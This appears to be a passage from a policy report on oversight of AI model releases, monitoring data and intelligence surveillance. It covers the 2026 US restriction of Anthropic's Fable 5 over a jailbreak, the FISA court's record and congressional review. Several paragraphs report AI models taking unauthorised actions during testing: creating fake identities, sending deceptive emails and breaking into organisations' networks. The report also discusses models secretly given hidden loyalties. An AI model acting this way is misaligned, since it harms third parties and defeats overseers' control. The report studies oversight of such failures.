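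Anthropic and the government then negotiated. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5*. On June 26 the government let selected government organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls (*Fable's Return and Fallout*). Fable 5 was available again the next day, 19 days after the order (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

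The letter lifting the controls cited several commitments by Anthropic as the basis for the decision. The company agreed to look for and report security risks and to disclose malicious use of the two models. Although the original order concerned one jailbreak, Anthropic also agreed to work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

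### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such request to an American AI company before a launch. OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it gave the model to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

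Axios reported that the government had approved these companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* says only that the company had "shared" their participation with the government, which leaves open who could veto a name. Sam Altman called the limited launch "bad news" and said the company had planned an open one. OpenAI objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default", according to Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch.

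The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only, because OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose its best model overnight. The Center is a left-leaning think tank that often criticizes Trump, and nobody has produced evidence of an explicit threat. Still, the inference is reasonable, because a company that has just seen this happen to a competitor will probably feel pressure to agree to a request from the same government.

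### De Mooy's five questions

Michelle De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, accepts that governments may review powerful models before release, but asks whether the review follows rules or depends on officials' discretion. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), she proposes that a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to find out what makes a model covered by the review framework, how long a review can last, who gets early access, how a developer can appeal, and what the public will learn. The government intervened against Anthropic and OpenAI before the framework existed, so those cases are evidence of how officials behave without published rules.

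Neither company could have predicted the government's action from a published standard. Officials acted against Fable 5 because of a jailbreak, not because it had crossed a known threshold, and they had not finished the benchmark when they asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. De Mooy points out that export rules have long included simple public thresholds, such as key lengths for encryption, while agencies kept their assessment methods classified. For AI, the nearest equivalent is the amount of computation used in training. Several laws and bills set thresholds at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Developers can measure this in advance, but better algorithms or further training can make a model more dangerous with little extra computation. De Mooy therefore wants a published figure only as a first filter, followed by tests of what the model can do. This seems workable,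 since the figure would not disclose which exploits the NSA can detect.

**How long a review lasts.** Anthropic's statement mentions no end date for the order, and OpenAI could promise a broad release only "in the coming weeks". De Mooy wants a fixed maximum, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons. This default puts pressure on reviewers to finish, but it could also let a dangerous model through if they were short of staff, so the legal power to extend a restriction has to be usable at short notice.

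De Mooy counted roughly 100 organisations with access by August but found no published criteria for choosing them. Early access to a model that is good at hacking lets a company find and fix its own security flaws before attackers get the same tool. The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election but not to the Democratic National Committee. No one has reported such a case, but outsiders would have trouble detecting one because they see neither the criteria nor a full list of who has access.

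**Appeals.** Anthropic's only known recourse was to talk to the officials who had imposed the order. OpenAI had agreed to a request, so it had no formal decision to challenge. Under its final section, Executive Order 14409 gives no one a right that a court could enforce against the government. A company could still sue under other laws, but it would be suing officials whose cooperation it needs for its next release. De Mooy asks for a written explanation, with narrow redactions for national security, and the chance to appeal to a different authority.

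The public learned of both restrictions from the companies and from journalists. Anthropic had to explain why a product used by hundreds of millions of people had disappeared, but a company whose unreleased model the government held back might say nothing. De Mooy proposes that the agencies publish yearly figures on the number, length and outcome of reviews, and promptly notify the public of any restriction. If they fail to report, she would require them to notify an inspector general or Congress, and if they keep failing, she would have the scheme expire or return to Congress for renewal.

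The government could fairly object that in a real emergency it may have to act within hours, on evidence it cannot share. De Mooy's scheme allows for this, and so does Anthropic, which wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set by law. The Center for American Progress also wants Congress to consider a temporary power of this kind, with mandatory disclosure and court review. These critics object more to the procedure than to the power itself. A fair procedure would also have protected the government from suspicion. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, and without published reasons outsiders cannot tell whether that fight influenced the shutdown.

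### Deeks's double black box

Even full access to the government's files might not be enough to judge its secret decisions about AI models. In *The Double Black Box*, a Just Security essay that previews her 2025 book of the same name, the law professor Ashley Deeks describes one black box inside another. Secrecy stops outsiders from seeing what a national security agency does, and inside that agency is an AI system whose workings even its programmers generally cannot follow. Deeks is writing about agencies that use AI, for example to find possible targets in drone footage, but the problem also arises when an agency judges an AI model in secret.

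Secrecy makes it harder for Congress and the courts to check the executive. Congressional committees have few staff with the necessary clearance and expertise, and courts largely defer to the executive on national security. Officials who rarely hear from outsiders are also more prone to sloppiness and groupthink, even if they mean well.

The AI system's own opacity then weakens the checks that remain. A government lawyer with full clearance may be unable to trace the data behind an algorithm, particularly when a contractor trained it. Legislators may not know that an agency used AI to write an intelligence report, so they would not know which reports to question. When a system makes a serious mistake, it may be unclear whether the programmer, the operator or the commander is to blame. In *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's book, Patel (2025)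 considers this account of how accountability fails in practice to be the book's main contribution.

A member of Congress with the right clearance could in principle read the tests in the NSA's benchmark and a model's score. They would then have to judge whether the score means that the model could break into a hospital's network or only that it does well on tests, and even the NSA's own staff may be unsure which is true. In the dispute over Fable 5, the two sides similarly disagreed about how much danger a known technique implied.

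Deeks does not think any single remedy will work. She first proposes that Congress pass a law on high-risk national security AI, modelled on the covert action statute. The law would require agencies to report certain uses of AI to Congress and would keep AI out of nuclear command and control. A new joint committee with permanent staff would build expertise. Within the executive branch, Deeks wants lawyers involved before an agency adopts a tool, interagency review of the riskiest tools, and an independent expert board with access to classified material. She also calls for "radical transparency" about why and how the military intends to use AI.

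Patel, who works on national security at the Brennan Center for Justice, supports much of this but doubts that the covert action model fits. That model depends on separate events that an agency can report one by one, whereas an AI system may run all day and produce countless outputs. Congress would first have to decide which outputs deserve a report. A pre-release review of an AI model is easier to report because it has a beginning, an end and a result, so Congress could require a report on every review.

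Deeks also hopes that allies, state governments and technology companies can restrain the executive, since each has information or cooperation that the executive needs. Patel is sceptical about the companies, which push hard for the use of AI in national security and may hide flaws in their own products. The events of June 2026 partly support both views. Anthropic and OpenAI publicly criticised the government, and without their statements the public would have known much less. But both complied, and Anthropic got its models back by making promises about future ones. Companies can evidently alert the public when a restriction hurts their business, but they have much less reason to do so when secrecy suits them.

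### The United Kingdom, the European Union and New York

Other governments also receive non-public information about AI models, under arrangements that differ mainly in their legal basis.

| Body | Legal basis | What it can obtain | What it publishes | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | No statute of its own; part of the science and technology ministry | What companies agree to share | Research and test results that it selects | Ministers, who answer to Parliament |
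| EU AI Office | The AI Act of 2024 | Documents, information and access to models, on pain of fines | No general duty to publish its evaluations | The EU's courts |
| New York's AI office, in the Department of Financial Services | The RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 | Reports of safety incidents within 72 hours | Annual reports | The state legislature and courts |

Like CAISI, the British institute relies on companies' consent, but it has been more open, even about its own mishaps. Nolan reports that in the summer of 2026 the institute disclosed that models under test had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. The models had created fake identities on GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off important safeguards. Its openness depends on its goodwill, since no law specific to the institute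 requires it to publish embarrassing results. A minister could also presumably restrict its publications, as the White House restricted CAISI's.

The EU has the most extensive written rules. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, so a developer can usually tell in advance whether the strictest duties apply. The European Commission can demand information from the developer, but must state its legal basis and purpose. If the documents are insufficient, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model through an ordinary interface or with access to the source code. Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The act thus addresses De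 Mooy's questions about coverage and appeal well, but does less for the public, which may never see what an evaluation found.

New York's law, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, relies on developers to report on themselves. The state attorney general will be able to seek penalties from large developers that fail to report or make false statements, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But if the state office receives an alarming report and does nothing, the public will have little chance of noticing, because it will see the office's annual reports but not the confidential reports behind them.

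## Approval by a secret court: the record of the FISA court

Lawmakers can also require officials to get a judge's permission before they use privileged access. The United States has done this for foreign intelligence since 1978, when Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) after revelations that the government had spied on civil rights activists, anti-war protesters and political opponents. The act created a court that meets in secret. The Chief Justice picks its eleven members from federal district judges, and a separate court of three judges reviews its decisions.

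The FISA court can question the government, refuse its requests and restrict or end a surveillance programme, so it formally has every power that a forum needs under Bovens's definition of accountability. Its record is a good test of whether judges can hold an agency to account when they depend on that agency for their facts.

### Individual applications

The court approves surveillance in two ways. The older one deals with a single target, and the Congressional Research Service (2026), in *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, lists its main requirements. In practice it runs as follows:

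1. A federal officer swears to the facts that make the target suspicious, and the attorney general approves the application.
2. The government sends the court a proposed version at least seven days before it wants a ruling.
3. The court's legal staff and the judge may raise questions, and government lawyers may then add facts, narrow the request or drop it.
4. The judge decides whether there is probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and that the target uses the phone, account or place in question.
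5. If the judge approves, the surveillance can run for a limited time. The government must apply again to extend it.

The judge sees the sworn statement and the government's plan for handling what it learns about Americans, but not normally the case file behind the statement. The proceeding is also ex parte, meaning the judge hears only from the government.

Judges also hear only the government's side when they issue ordinary search warrants, but a criminal defendant can usually challenge the warrant later. Most people the government monitors under FISA never find out. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) counts an estimated 606 targets under individual orders in 2025. That year, the government gave notice in only six criminal proceedings that it meant to use certain FISA information.

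### The yearly Section 702 package

Section 702 covers surveillance of foreigners abroad who use American phone, email and cloud services. Congress added it to FISA in 2008 so that agencies would not need a separate court order for each person. The provision lapsed in June 2026, but surveillance continues under an approval the court gave in March.

Each year the attorney general and the Director of National Intelligence sent the court a package with four parts:

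- Certifications named the kinds of intelligence the agencies wanted. By 2025 these covered foreign governments, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and drug trafficking.
- Targeting rules told analysts how to check that an email address or phone number belonged to a foreigner abroad who was likely to have such intelligence.
- Minimisation rules limited how agencies could keep, use and share information about Americans.
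- Querying rules governed when staff could search the messages already collected.

A FISA court judge checked the government's surveillance procedures against the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches, and could approve them for up to a year. NSA and FBI analysts then chose the targets, about 350,000 in 2025, and no judge ruled on any of them individually.

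A FISA court judge sees the rules and a record of known violations, but doesn't read the intercepted messages or watch staff search them. Justice Department lawyers review every NSA targeting decision, and the government must report to the court each violation it identifies. The court can then demand explanations and remedies. If the government fails to notice or report a violation, the court will probably not learn of it.

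The FISA court does make agencies correct their rules. In February 2025 it refused a new certification on drug trafficking because the NSA's and CIA's procedures did not spell out a stricter standard for information about Americans. The agencies rewrote the procedures, and the court approved the new version in April.

### Approval rates

Lawfare noted in 2013 that the court approved over 99% of the government's submissions each year. Critics called it a rubber stamp. The presiding judge, Reggie Walton, replied to two senators in a letter for the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2013) that 24.4% of matters from July to September 2013 underwent substantive changes because of the court's questions or actions. The government had also withheld some applications after learning that a judge would probably refuse them.

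The two ways of counting still produce very different results. For 2025, the Department of Justice (2026) reported 254 final applications for surveillance or physical searches. The court approved all 250 that asked for electronic surveillance and modified the orders in eight cases. The same document gives the courts' count, which starts from the proposed version of each application. By that count, judges received 257 applications, granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, and denied 15 in part and three in full.

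The FISA court changed or refused about 39% of these requests in 2025. For the same kinds of application in 2024, the share was about 26%, according to figures from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. The totals don't separate important modifications, such as shortening the time allowed for surveillance, from those that only add a duty to report back.

These numbers are good evidence that the judges read what they receive. In January 2025, for example, the court refused an FBI request to use a classified technique because the FBI had not shown probable cause that a foreign power or its agent used each place it wanted to monitor. Walton also wrote that the court's legal staff may meet the government two or three times a week (Texas Public Radio, 2013). These meetings help explain why so few weak applications reach a final ruling, but they could also make the court too comfortable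 with the lawyers it is supposed to check. Approval and modification rates do not show how often a judge has relied on a false or incomplete statement.

### The Carter Page applications

In October 2016 the FBI obtained an order to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign. It obtained three renewals in 2017, and a different judge approved each of the four applications.

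In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, an internal watchdog with access to the FBI's files, reported 17 significant errors and omissions in those applications. The FBI had not told the court that Page had earlier given the CIA information about his contacts with Russian intelligence officers. It had also left out statements that undermined a dossier of allegations the applications relied on. An FBI lawyer had altered an email to say that Page was "not a source" for the CIA, and later pleaded guilty to making a false statement. The inspector general found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias had led the FBI to open the investigation, but found the FBI's explanations for the errors unsatisfactory. The Justice Department later conceded to the court that at least the last two applications lacked sufficient grounds.

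The inspector general then checked 29 other applications to see whether the Page case was unusual. FBI rules required agents to keep a file with a supporting document for every factual claim. The FBI could not find the files for four applications. Auditors found apparent errors or unsupported statements in all of the other 25, about 20 per application. The Justice Department and the FBI looked more closely at all 29 applications and counted 209 errors. They judged four of these to be material, meaning capable of affecting the court's decision. They were judging their own work, but if they were roughly right, most of the errors were harmless and the Page applications were unusually misleading.

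The judges had little chance of spotting the omissions. Although a judge can notice a weak argument in a sworn statement, a well-written statement gives no sign that a fact has been left out. Finding the omissions required access to the FBI's own records, and they were not found until more than two years after the surveillance had ended.

Congress responded with the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of April 2024. Applicants must now certify that their applications are accurate and complete, and include any evidence they know of that might clear the target. The same judge must generally handle every extension of surveillance against an American, so that the judge knows what the government said in the original application. Officials who deliberately mislead the court face dismissal or suspension without pay. These changes are useful, but the applicant still decides which facts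 might help the target, and someone with access to the file still has to check those decisions.

### FBI searches for Americans' data

Section 702 surveillance can legally target only foreigners, but foreigners write to Americans, so agencies collect many Americans' messages too. The FBI can then search its share of the collection for a particular American by name, phone number or email address. Critics call this search, officially a "US person query", a "backdoor search" because reading the same person's messages directly would require a warrant or an individual FISA order.

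The FBI has often broken its own rules. *Mum's the Word on FISA Section 702 Reauthorization* (Marquis, 2025) reports that in 2022 the FISA court found the FBI had run about 278,000 improper queries. Marquis, a former CIA officer, attributes these partly to staff who misunderstood the standard and partly to databases that included Section 702 data in searches by default. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) reports that the FBI searched without good grounds for the messages of people including protesters, journalists, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, campaigns for stricter limits on such searches.

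The official counts have since fallen by more than 90%.

| Year to the end of November | US person queries by the FBI |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The government has changed how it counts the FBI's US person queries. Its figure for 2021 was up to 3.4 million, but the method used then counted repeated searches, and more than half of the total came from an investigation of foreign cyberattacks. Starting with the 2022 figure, the FBI has counted each search term once, however often staff use it. The total is now inflated by a different rule, because when one search in a batch of 50 concerns an American, the FBI counts all 50 as US person queries.

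Much of the fall is probably real, because the FBI changed its systems and rules. Staff must now choose to include Section 702 data in a search, give a written reason before searching for an American, and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer. The 2024 act made such safeguards compulsory, required the Justice Department to audit every US person query within 180 days, and banned most searches made only to find evidence of a crime. The FISA court noted an improvement in March 2025, and in October 2025 the inspector general concluded that the FBI was no longer breaking the rules on the scale it had a few years earlier.

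Marquis reports that FBI staff gave the inspector general other explanations for the fall, such as paperwork, fatigue from audits and fear of discipline. Some staff may therefore be avoiding legitimate searches as well as improper ones.

The counts are also incomplete. In August 2024, according to the Brennan Center, Justice Department overseers learned that the FBI had a "filtering" tool that let staff search Section 702 data outside the new rules. The FBI had not recorded reasons for these searches or obtained approval for them, and nobody had counted or audited them. The department told the court that it had switched the tool off in early 2025. The true figure for 2024 is therefore higher than 5,518 by an unknown amount, and the FBI's improved compliance rate covers only the searches it recorded.

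### Whether a search should need a warrant

Defenders of Section 702 argue first that it is valuable. Marquis cites an NSA figure that 60% of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing in 2024 drew on it. Defenders also argue that the agencies already hold the data lawfully and often search it early in an investigation, before they could show probable cause. ODNI estimates that in 2025 the FBI used 786 search terms mainly to protect the person concerned, for example to find victims of a cyberattack, and 3,934 for people who were targets or subjects of an investigation.

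In Senate testimony, Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center argued for a warrant requirement, saying that Section 702 has become a source of warrantless access to Americans' messages, which Congress did not intend (Goitein, 2026). The government calls the collection of these messages incidental but has refused to estimate how many Americans it affects. The FISA court has found the rules for searching the collected data consistent with the Fourth Amendment, but a federal court in Brooklyn ruled in 2025 that the government should have obtained a warrant before searching for one terrorism suspect.

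Marquis mentions a compromise that would let staff search freely but require a court order before they read the results. This would address the objection that nobody can show probable cause before knowing whether any results exist, but it would still fail if staff ignored it. Between 2018 and 2024, the law required the FBI to get a warrant before reading Americans' data in a subset of criminal investigations, and according to Goitein the FBI never complied.

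### Amici and published opinions

Congress tried to make the court less one-sided and less secret with the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015. Under this law, the court appoints an amicus (an outside lawyer or technical expert with a security clearance) when an application raises a new or significant question of law, unless the judge finds an appointment inappropriate.

The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counted seven amicus appointments, involving five people, and 352 individual applications in 2024. The judges never rejected an amicus as inappropriate that year. Appointments are rare because the rule requires an amicus for new legal questions, which most applications do not raise. This limits what amici can do. The problems with the Page applications were factual, so the rule would not have required an amicus. An amicus who took part would have seen only the materials the court thought relevant,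 which are much less than the FBI's file.

The 2024 act requires the court to appoint an amicus in Section 702 reviews unless the judge finds the appointment inappropriate or likely to cause undue delay. An opposing voice can do the most good in these reviews because one ruling affects hundreds of thousands of targets. But Goitein objects that the act also restricted the issues amici may raise and favoured former government staff as candidates. Former officials understand the programmes, which helps in a short secret hearing, but they may also share the agencies' assumptions, a mild form of capture.

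The 2015 law also required the government to review the court's major opinions for publication, and the 2024 act set a 180-day deadline for that review. For a while the government met the deadline. It released the February 2025 ruling on drug trafficking on the 180th day and the March 2025 opinion on the main Section 702 package on the 178th. The public learned of the FBI's filtering tool from the March opinion.

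### The March 2026 opinion

The court approved the next year's package on March 17, 2026, in an opinion that the government has not published. Outsiders know about the opinion only from press reports and from senators who have read it.

The FBI had been using another filtering tool much like the first, this time apparently with the Justice Department's approval, according to the Brennan Center, which cites the New York Times and the Washington Post. The NSA and CIA reportedly used similar tools. *Senators* (2026), the website VPNLab's account of a WIRED report, adds that the court objected to filters that let analysts pick out Americans' messages without the approvals, written reasons or records that the law requires.

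The dispute is about whether it counts as a query when an analyst opens a foreign target's messages, as the rules allow, and then filters them by an American's name. If it does, staff break the law every time they do it without approval, whereas the safeguards don't apply if it is only a way of sorting messages. The court reportedly decided that it is a query but let the programme continue for another year. Its reasons are secret, but one plausible reason is that refusing would have ended surveillance of some 350,000 targets because of a fault in how staff searched the results. Refusal is the court's main penalty, and the court will probably hesitate to use it when the effect is that drastic.

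Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Intelligence Committee and a long-standing critic of the programme, told colleagues that the opinion describes "serious abuses" that affect Americans' rights. He could give the details only in a classified letter, which senators had to read in a secure office (Wyden, 2026). At the end of April, Wyden had obtained a promise from the committee's leaders, who asked the administration in a letter to release the opinion within 15 days (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*, 2026). The administration did not comply.

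The 180-day deadline passed on September 13. Baratta (2026), in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*, reported soon afterwards that the opinion was still secret. Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accuses the administration of breaking the law to hide its misconduct. Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff demanded an explanation by November 6. On November 24 EPIC, a privacy group, sued for the opinion under the Freedom of Information Act. The surveillance continues whether or not the government releases the opinion, so the deadline evidently depends on the government's willingness to meet it.

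### The lapse of Section 702

Congress had set Section 702 to expire in April 2026 but passed short extensions, including one of 45 days on April 30 (The Intercept, 2026). In June, a dispute over Bill Pulte's appointment as acting Director of National Intelligence complicated a further extension, according to CBS News' *House to take up last-minute extension of key FISA spy power* (2026). Section 702 was automatically repealed on June 12.

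The surveillance continued. The Congressional Research Service explains that a transition clause keeps existing orders in force until they expire, companies must still comply with them, and the FISA court still supervises the programme. The Brennan Center calculates that the March approval runs until March 17, 2027. After that, without a new law, the government would generally need a separate order for each target.

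The Republican chairs of two Senate committees had already asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio on June 6 to have the intelligence agencies look for other ways to collect the same information and, "if necessary," draft an executive order. The government has bypassed the court before. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush authorised secret programmes known as Stellar Wind, one of which collected communications between Americans and suspected foreign terrorists without the court orders that FISA required. Journalists revealed this in 2005.

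In early December 2026, Congress had still not settled whether to renew Section 702. The government's top intelligence and law enforcement officials had urged Congress in November to restore it, warning that delay would endanger lives. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that supporters hoped to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress takes office in January. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and a supporter of Section 702, expected a renewal next year to produce "a very different 702." According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), more than 25 civil society groups opposed adding it to the defence bill without a proper debate and asked for a warrant requirement.

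### A court for access to AI systems

Section 702 may already cover conversations with AI models. In 2024 Congress extended it to most service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, and an AI company plausibly fits that description. But Section 702 concerns foreign intelligence, so it does not govern how a company reads its own users' chats or how officials inspect a model before release.

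A new law could create a court for these kinds of access, with a yearly procedure modelled on Section 702:

1. A company or agency submits its rules. For monitoring data, these say what software scans, when a person may read a chat, who may search stored chats and when the police are told. For model internals, they say who may open, copy or change them, and with whose approval.
2. It also submits its record for the past year, including the number of searches and police referrals, the violations it found and its access logs.
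3. An amicus with technical staff argues for users and the public, and can pull log entries at random.
4. The judge approves, amends or refuses the rules. Any approval ends after a year.
5. A redacted opinion appears within 180 days. If the government blocks it, the approval lapses after a short grace period.

Steps 3 and 5 respond to failures of the FISA system. A random sample would reduce the applicant's control over which facts the court sees, and an automatic lapse would give officials a reason to meet the publication deadline. The court would also need penalties milder than shutting everything down, such as suspending a single search tool.

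Some acts are specific enough for an individual order, such as a police request that a company identify who typed a certain prompt. Emergencies would need an exception, which could be modeled on FISA's rule that the attorney general can start emergency surveillance and apply to the court within seven days. The workload would still be heavy. If OpenAI kept making 200 police referrals a quarter, it alone would produce about 800 cases a year, more than twice the number of individual applications the FISA court received in 2024. Judges could review a sample of referrals, but they could not approve every flagged chat.

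The law would have to define a search more carefully than the FISA rules did. AI companies run software over all their users' conversations, and staff can sort, summarise or group the results without searching for a name. A definition based on the tool would soon be out of date. A better one might cover any step that brings an identifiable user's conversation to a person's attention, whatever software performs it. This would leave automatic scanning to the yearly rules and apply stricter safeguards when someone starts to read, much like the compromise on FBI queries.

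American federal courts normally decide disputes between opposing parties, and the FISA court fits that tradition mainly because judges have long issued warrants. Approving a private company's internal rules would depart further from that tradition, which also raises a constitutional difficulty. Congress might do better to give that task to a regulator, with a right of appeal to the courts, and reserve the secret court for government access.

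Disputes over unreleased models would suit a court better than surveillance does, because the company knows about the restriction and can fight it. Anthropic could have contested the evidence against Fable 5 in a closed hearing. But OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6, and when a company and the government agree, no one at the hearing has a reason to object, except perhaps an amicus.

Such a court would catch some misuse of monitoring data. It would force a company to commit in advance to a threshold for calling the police, which OpenAI's published statements did not make clear in the Tumbler Ridge case. A judge could then check the logs against the rules. The court would probably miss an employee who uses a real case as a pretext to open a former partner's chat. It would also miss any search that leaves no log entry, as the FISA court did until Justice Department overseers found the FBI's first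 filtering tool.

The court would be less reliable at detecting concealment. An applicant can mislead a judge by leaving out a bad test result, as the FBI misled judges about Page. Random checks and penalties for false statements would help, but only with records that exist. The public may not learn the truth even when judges discover it, as with the unpublished March 2026 opinion.

A court like the FISA court would mostly miss tampering with a model. A judge could require two people to approve every change to the weights and punish a company that ignored the rule. But if the people authorised to train a model gave it a secret loyalty, their paperwork could still be in order. Finding the loyalty would take a technical audit, which the court could order but not carry out.

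Failure to look would be the hardest failure for a court to catch, because judges rule on requests for permission to act, and someone who ignores an alarm doesn't file one. Before its review in July 2026, Anthropic would not have told a judge about its models' break-ins, because it had not yet noticed them. A judge could demand yearly figures on unread alarms and unreviewed tests, but only after realising that those figures mattered. Legislative committees and inspectors general can open an inquiry without waiting for an application.

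## Legislative committees, inspectors general and watchdog boards

Legislative committees, inspectors general and watchdog boards can review what an agency has already done, including actions it never sought permission for. In the United States, the modern form of this review dates from 1975.

### The Church Committee

In December 1974 Seymour Hersh reported in the New York Times that the CIA had spied on Americans inside the United States. A month later the Senate set up a temporary committee under Frank Church, a Democrat from Idaho. Its staff interviewed some 800 people and went through 110,000 documents before it published its final report in April 1976.

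The committee found that the CIA had opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million letters over two decades. The FBI had tried to ruin Martin Luther King and had sent him an anonymous letter that he took as a suggestion that he kill himself. For about 30 years, three American telegraph companies had given the NSA and its predecessors copies of millions of private telegrams without a warrant. OpenAI's referrals to the police are far narrower than that arrangement, but they also involve no judge.

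The members of Congress responsible for overseeing the CIA had mostly chosen not to examine its work. In 1956 one of them, Senator Leverett Saltonstall, told the Senate that the CIA was willing to talk but that there were things he would rather not know. The Senate therefore created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House did the same in 1977.

A parallel House inquiry under Otis Pike showed how weak a committee is if it cannot publish. The House voted in January 1976 to withhold the Pike report until the White House had cleared it. The public read much of the report only because someone leaked it to the Village Voice.

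### Police patrols and fire alarms

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguish two ways for a legislature to oversee an agency. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators, on their own initiative, inspect a sample of the agency's work for violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, they make rules that let citizens and interest groups learn what the agency is doing and complain, and they step in when someone complains.

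McCubbins and Schwartz argue that Congress sensibly prefers "fire alarm" oversight, which responds to complaints, to "police patrols", in which legislators inspect a sample of agency activity themselves. Patrols waste time on conduct that harms nobody, and the sample may miss conduct that does. With fire alarms, the people who are harmed do most of the searching, and legislators get credit for helping them. Congress may therefore be overseeing agencies fairly effectively, with little effort, even when it seems to be neglecting oversight.

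The argument assumes that people know when an agency has harmed them, but the Americans whose letters the CIA opened did not. The same problem can keep complaints out of court. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to Section 702 because the lawyers, journalists and activists who brought it could not show that the government was monitoring them.

Secrecy can silence legislators as well. In March 2013, Senator Wyden publicly asked the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected any data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, "not wittingly". Wyden knew this was wrong but could not say why without revealing classified information. Three months later, Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents showing that the NSA did collect such data.

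Fire-alarm oversight, which relies on complaints, works for some problems in AI monitoring. A user whom a company bans can complain, and so can a developer whose model the government blocks. But a user will probably never find out that an employee read their chats out of curiosity, and the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed the break-ins. Only patrols, in which overseers look for problems themselves, are likely to find such cases.

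The rarer violations are, the more records an inspector has to check to find one. Suppose a log records each time an employee opens a chat, and one in every 1,000 of these accesses is improper. An inspector who checks 3,000 entries at random has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of selecting at least one violation. If the rate is one in 100,000, the inspector has to check about 300,000 entries for the same chance. This assumes that the log is complete and that the inspector can recognise improper access, which may look exactly like proper access.

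### Five parts of a working reviewer

A reviewer overseeing a secret programme needs access to records, staff who can understand them, protection from dismissal, power to publish and some power to compel change. The table compares five kinds of body on these points. The Dutch body, the CTIVD, reviews the country's intelligence services.

| Body | Access to records | Technical staff | Protection from dismissal | Power to publish | Power to compel change |
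|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence committees | Broad in law, but agencies control much of it in practice | Few | Members answer to voters and party leaders | Can vote to release secrets, but normally ask the executive to declassify them | Can issue subpoenas, cut budgets and change the law |
| US inspectors general | Their own agency's records; some agency heads can block an inquiry on security grounds | Varies by agency | The president must give Congress 30 days' notice and reasons | Reports, after the agency removes secrets | None; they recommend |
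| US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Executive branch records, including classified ones | Small staff, at times including technologists | Disputed in court | Unclassified reports | None; it recommends |
| UK Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Whatever the Commissioner needs from the authorities under review | Inspectors and a panel of technical advisers | Removal normally takes a vote of both Houses of Parliament | Annual report, from which the prime minister can cut passages | Judges can refuse warrants |
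| Dutch CTIVD | Direct access to the services' own systems | In-house technical experts | Fixed terms; dismissal only on grounds set by law | Public reports with secret annexes | Since 2024, can halt certain cyber operations, subject to appeal |

The notice requirement gives inspectors general only limited protection against dismissal. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 of them by email without the required notice. That September, a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general, reasoning that the president could give notice and dismiss them again a month later.

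The British system combines approval in advance with review afterwards. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister must decide that an interception is necessary and proportionate before authorising it. A judicial commissioner, who must be a serving or former senior judge, then reviews that decision and can refuse it. Officials call this the "double lock". In an urgent case the minister can act alone, but the warrant lapses if a judicial commissioner doesn't approve it within three working days. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's inspectors later visit the agencies to examine how they used their warrants.

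The judges still depend on what the agencies tell them. MI5, the domestic security service, stored intercepted data for years without proper safeguards, while giving the impression in its warrant applications that the safeguards were in place. This became public in 2019, and a tribunal later found that MI5 had acted unlawfully. The FBI's omissions in the Carter Page applications similarly misled American judges.

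British law also helps some people complain about surveillance errors. When the Commissioner finds a serious error that harmed someone, and disclosure is in the public interest, the Commissioner must tell that person and explain how to take the matter to a tribunal. A similar duty would work well for AI companies, because a user who learns of a wrongful search can complain about it.

### The CIA's search of Senate computers

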